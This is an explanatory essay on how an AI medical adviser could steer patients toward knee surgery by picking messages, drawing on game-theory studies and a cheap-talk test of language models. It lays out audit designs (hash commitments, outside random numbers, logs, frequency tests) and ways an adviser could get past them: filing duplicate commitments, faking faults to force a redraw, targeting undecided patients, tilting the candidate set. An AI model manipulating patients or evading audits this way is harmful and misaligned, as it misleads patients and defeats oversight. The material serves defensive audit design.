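Suspicious listeners can make the opposite mistake. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were long or short on average, after a contestant with a known interest in one answer showed them one of the sticks. Two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick that only weakly supported the contestant's side, their belief in that side fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the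 other participants stayed at 50.

An honest draw can therefore mislead a patient who doesn't believe it was random. If the knee adviser draws a mild message in favour of surgery, a patient who assumes the adviser picked its best argument will conclude that the case for surgery is weak.

### The cherry-picking trap

Suspicion can also hurt whoever does the picking. In the main example of *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), a proposer privately sees eight workable policies and offers one to a responder, who accepts it or keeps the status quo, worth 0 to both. Each policy gives the proposer x and the responder 2 − x. The values of x are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small values are common and large ones rare. A policy picked at random is worth 1 to each side on average, and 86% of policies benefit both.

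The responder can evaluate the proposal a quarter of the time. Otherwise they know only that the proposer chose it. If they could never evaluate it, the proposer would always offer the policy with the largest x. The largest x averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or 2.72, so the responder would lose 0.72 on average by accepting and would refuse.

When responders have a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate a proposal, those who can't evaluate it accept about 17% of the time in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. If they always accepted, the proposer would offer harmful policies so often that responders would do better to refuse. If they always refused, only policies that benefit both sides could pass, so the proposer would offer only those, and responders would do better to accept. At the 17% rate, the proposer offers a harmful policy only if it is worth at least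 about three times as much to the proposer as the best policy that benefits both sides. Although 84% of offers would benefit both sides, only 34% pass.

| How the proposal is chosen | Proposer's average payoff | Responder's average payoff | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer picks | 0.58 | 0.10 | 34% |
| Uniform random draw | 0.90 | 1.03 | 97% |
| The proposer is bound to offer only policies that benefit both | 1.47 | 0.53 | nearly 100% |

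Under the random draw, a responder who can't evaluate the proposal accepts it, because an average policy is worth 1 to them. A responder who can evaluate it refuses the 14% of policies that would harm them. Every policy is worth 2 to the pair, so their combined payoff is twice the acceptance rate. Giving up the choice makes the average proposal worse for the proposer, but so many more proposals pass that the proposer still gains 55%.

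Ali and colleagues prove that both sides prefer random selection when the probability that the responder can evaluate proposals is low enough. For this to hold, an average policy must benefit the responder, and the proposer's favourite must harm the responder on average. In the example, this takes at least four policies. If responders can usually evaluate proposals, the proposer does better by choosing the policy. As the number of policies grows, responders become more distrustful and the acceptance rate falls towards 25%, although almost every offer would benefit both sides.

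Announcing a random draw would not make it credible. If responders believed the announcement and accepted, a proposer who secretly picked the largest x every time would earn more than 2.0 instead of 0.90. Responders would know this, so they would need proof that the draw was random.

### Offering several options

A simpler remedy is to make the proposer offer a menu of options. A responder who can't tell the options apart picks one at random, which makes the proposer's favourite less likely to be chosen. If no responder can evaluate any policy, a menu of two keeps acceptance worthwhile with up to six policies, compared with three without the menu.

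A short menu can backfire when some responders can evaluate the options. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that a responder can evaluate them, a menu of two lowers the acceptance rate from 34% to about 25%. A proposer with a single offer has to choose between satisfying responders who can judge it and exploiting those who can't. With two offers, the proposer can include a good policy for the first group and a harmful one for the second, so responders who can't tell them apart refuse both.

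When there are many policies, the menu in this example has to contain at least 37% of them for the responder to accept blindly. A blind pick from the proposer's favourites is a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of policies on the menu. In an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the top fraction q averages 1 + ln(1/q), which stays below the responder's break-even value of 2 as long as q is above 1/e, or 0.37. A quantilizer that ranks by the proposer's own interest can thus keep a listener's trust, but only if q is fairly large and the listener can check it.

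The knee adviser example shows why the choice of menu matters. Three messages picked for their support of surgery average 0.67, only slightly less than the 0.69 of the strongest one. Three different messages drawn at random typically average within about 0.05 of 0.50.

### From policies to messages

Patients are in much the same position as the responder. They see one message but not the alternatives, and most can't judge how representative it is. They also have more reason to be suspicious when the adviser can write more candidates. A random draw deserves their trust only if an average draw from the admissible set is not misleading, which parallels the condition that an average policy must benefit the responder.

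But the responder in the model accepts or refuses a policy, while a patient can discount a message, look things up or ask a surgeon, and both treatments remain available. The model's policies are also generated at random from a distribution the responder knows, whereas an adviser may write its own candidate messages. The payoffs of 0.90 and 1.03 are therefore not a forecast for medical advice.

The biggest difference may be that an adviser that picks its messages is caught in the trap only when listeners are suspicious. In the experiment with index funds, participants followed a chatbot presented as the bank's about as readily as one presented neutrally. If patients are that trusting, an adviser loses little by picking its messages and has no incentive to give up the choice, so the hospital or a regulator would have to impose the draw.

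### When a selected message is more informative

Someone who knows how evidence was selected can sometimes learn more from it than from a random sample. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare random data with the highest results from a larger sample. Suppose each message reports one study, and each study's result equals the true benefit of surgery plus an error. If the errors are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest of ten errors has a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.59. A reader who knows that the adviser picked the highest of ten results can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise estimate than a random study would give.

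Whether reporting the highest of k results helps or hurts the reader depends on the ratio f/F, the density of the errors divided by their cumulative distribution. It helps if the logarithm of this ratio is concave, as with normal errors, and hurts if it is convex, as with exponential errors. With Gumbel errors the logarithm is a straight line, and selection only shifts the distribution of the reported result by log k, so a reader who knows k neither gains nor loses.

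Readers of an AI adviser's messages will rarely know k, the number of candidates the adviser chose from. In a 2018 working paper, Di Tillio and colleagues show that with Gumbel errors, any uncertainty about k leaves the reader worse off. With normal errors, a reader unsure whether k is 1 or 2 often still does better than with random data. But an AI adviser could search ten thousand candidates as easily as ten. The largest of ten thousand normal errors averages about 3.85 standard deviations, so a reader who assumed ten candidates and subtracted 1.54 would overestimate the benefit of surgery by about 2.3 standard deviations. A message that really was drawn at random needs no correction, which is a strong practical reason to prefer it.

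Uncertainty about what the adviser left out also harms honest advisers. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) models a sender with a large dataset who can drop observations but can't invent them. A clinic where 60 of 100 patients did well could leave out 25 of the failures and report 60 successes among 75 patients, a success rate of 80%. A smaller clinic that actually had 60 successes among 75 patients would report the same figures. Readers can't tell the two apart, so they discount the honest clinic's report too. If readers know how much data each clinic has, the deception fails. This is a reason for the knee adviser to publish how many candidates it wrote, along with the one it sent.

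### Whether current models select strategically

This matters mainly because language models adjust their messages to suit their own interests. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a standard economic game of "cheap talk", in which messages cost nothing to send and the receiver can't verify them. The model sees a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess the number, but the model's payoff is highest if the guess is too high by a fixed amount, called the bias.

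Receivers in such a game should expect exaggeration, so they have no reason to believe a precise claim. According to the theory, the sender can credibly reveal only which of a few ranges contains the number, with fewer ranges when the bias is larger. With a bias of 0.12, the receiver learns only whether the number is above or below 0.26, even in the most informative equilibrium. The table compares the theory with the models' messages on a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals the number fully).

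| Bias | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information revealed, theory | Information revealed, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models usually stated the number plus their bias, so a receiver familiar with their messages could subtract the bias. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allowed, the four reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. So some models could produce the strategic message, but they didn't do so unprompted.

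This is mildly good news for a hospital that uses a general-purpose model. But as Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out, the models had nothing to gain from being vague in their test. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, and a sender does best against such a receiver by revealing the number. The game also didn't give the models a set of true messages to choose from, and nobody had trained them on what receivers decided. The test is therefore weak evidence about an adviser that has learned which true messages lead to surgery.

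### Committing to the list and the rule

The hospital can try to make picking detectable. Before anyone knows the random number, it records the candidate messages, their groups, their probabilities and the rule that turns a number into a message. It then publishes a cryptographic hash of this record, a short code computed from the text. Anyone who later receives the record can recompute the code, and nobody can feasibly find a different record that gives the same code. The record should include a long random string, so that outsiders can't work out its contents by trying likely messages.

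An adviser can still steer the draw by committing more than once. If it files two records for the same patient, with the messages in different random orders, it can wait for the random number and then reveal whichever record gives the message more favourable to surgery. This best-of-2 selection raises the average chance of surgery to 0.57, or about 67 extra operations per 1,000 patients. An independent party should therefore accept only one record per question and timestamp it.

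The adviser might also keep its commitment and then add to it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one investigation but can privately run more and report only the helpful results. The commitment can lose part of its value if the listener is sufficiently unsure how many more the sender could run and the sender could gain by running them. If the listener knows the maximum, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running that many extra investigations, even uninformative ones, and reporting them all. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), however, finds that the outcome of full commitment can still arise if the listener takes selective reporting into account. In practice, an adviser could set a public limit on the number of messages per question and number them, so that a missing message leaves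 a gap in the numbering.

The rule also has to cover messages that the hospital withdraws after committing to them. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) shows why, using two opposed advocates who choose which observations to display. A fifth of the observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. If each advocate can move all its display space to the observations it prefers, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and a reader who averages them gets 6.5. If the space for a withheld observation stays empty, the displayed average is 5 when there are many observations.

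Suppose a late safety check withdraws the eight knee messages least favourable to surgery. If the software splits their probability among the other twelve, the average chance of surgery becomes 0.58, or 80 extra operations per 1,000 patients. If it instead replaces any withdrawn message it draws with a standard text that leaves patients at 0.50, the average is about 0.55. This prevents 32 of the 80 extra operations.

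### Drawing a number that nobody controls

Since language models randomize badly, the random number must come from outside the adviser. The hospital could use a public service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times, and name in advance which number it will use. Alternatively, the hospital could commit to a secret number from 1 to 20. The patient then picks one from the same range, and the software adds the two, subtracting 20 if the total is above 20. If either party chose at random without knowing the other's number, all 20 results are equally likely.

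The weak point is that an interrupted draw can be repeated. Suppose the adviser sees the result before the patient does and reports a technical fault whenever the message favours physiotherapy. If the software then draws once more, the average chance of surgery rises to 0.55, which means 50 extra operations per 1,000 patients, even though both draws used sound random numbers. The hospital can prevent this by resuming an interrupted draw with the same number.

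If the draw uses public numbers, patients may have to wait for the next one, and whoever runs the service could leak it early. Combining numbers from two independent services protects against a leak or manipulation at one of them.

### Logging the unsent messages

For each conversation, the hospital should store the full list of admissible messages, the random number and the message sent. An auditor can then repeat the draw and check that it gives the same message. This tests each conversation separately, so the auditor doesn't have to infer cheating from averages. If 1% of messages bypassed the draw, a random check of 300 conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

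A log may be incomplete even if every entry in it is genuine. The adviser may have written a thousand candidates and forwarded only twenty, or someone may have sent a message through another channel. The software should record candidates as the generator produces them, including those the filter rejects. Patients should also keep copies of the messages they receive so that the auditor can compare them with the log.

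Legal duties to report don't guarantee complete records either. Dai and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that were legally required to report results to the US authorities within a year, and only 41% did so on time. A hospital that can lose inconvenient entries without penalty will probably have gaps in its log too. Entries also contain health information, so the hospital can't simply publish them. It could give each patient their own record and let an independent auditor inspect a random sample of the rest.

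### Testing the frequencies

Outsiders who don't trust the log can still compare each message's stated probability with how often patients received it. This test needs far fewer people than a test of patients' decisions. To steer by 2 points, an adviser could send the message at 0.69 to about one patient in ten and draw fairly for the others. That message would reach about 15 of every 100 patients instead of 5, which an auditor would notice quickly.

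A more careful adviser could spread the cheating over many messages. If it sent messages favouring surgery 60% of the time instead of 50%, it would also shift decisions by 2 percentage points, but no single message would stand out. An auditor who counted the messages favouring each side would need about 200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this, while a test that compared patients' decisions would need 9,800 per group.

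An auditor who tests the frequency of each of 20 messages separately at the usual 5% level has about a 64% chance of wrongly flagging an honest adviser, so the auditor should use a single test for all 20. If the adviser writes new messages for every patient, it may never send the same one twice. The auditor then has to compare the positions of the sent messages on the committed lists, or which way each message leans.

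The adviser can also cheat on who receives which message while keeping the totals correct. Suppose half the patients have already decided, split evenly between the treatments, and the adviser can tell who they are. It gives them the ten messages that favour physiotherapy, which don't change their choices, and gives the undecided patients the ten that favour surgery. Each message still reaches one patient in 20, but the undecided patients choose surgery 60% of the time. Across all patients the average is 55%, so the adviser causes 50 extra operations per 1,000 patients and still passes the test. The auditor can look for this by testing the frequencies within groups of similar patients, but repeating individual draws from the log is more reliable.

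### Patients who cannot check

Few patients will recompute a hash, so most will have to trust an auditor instead of the adviser. That is an improvement if the auditor has no stake in operations and patients' groups can replace it. The hospital may also benefit from helping more patients check the draw. In the model of Ali and colleagues, both sides gain as the responder becomes more likely to be able to evaluate proposals, up to the point where responders who can't evaluate them always accept.

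Patients who have no proof that the draw was random can still limit how far any one message moves them. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, derive the best rule for someone whose adviser reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise tries to do as much harm as possible. The listener takes reports inside a "trust region" at face value and treats reports outside it as if they lay at its edge. For a question with two possible answers, the region is an interval around the listener's initial belief. If the adviser is less than 50% likely to be truthful, the interval shrinks to that belief, and the listener should ignore the advice. The rule assumes the adviser reports a probability, so a patient reading a paragraph about knees could follow it only loosely.

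### A fair draw from an unfair set

The filter that left twelve knee messages averaging 0.58 could pass all of these checks. The hospital could commit to the twelve messages, draw one using a public random number, log the other eleven each time and send all twelve equally often. The filter would still cause 80 extra operations per 1,000 patients, because the checks compare the message sent with the committed list but don't compare that list with a balanced account.

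Proving that the draw was random could increase the harm. Suppose a message moves suspicious patients only half as far as trusting ones, so the tilted set steers them by 4 points. If the hospital convinced them that it had drawn the message at random, they might stop discounting it, and the steering would rise to 8 points. The proof would be accurate, but patients would probably take it as a sign that the advice was balanced.

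The hospital should therefore describe the set along with the draw. Telling patients "This message was chosen at random from 12, of which 10 favour surgery" gives them a reason to ask why the set is so uneven. Someone other than the adviser should count the messages that favour surgery, since the adviser could make the same set look balanced by falsely reporting six.
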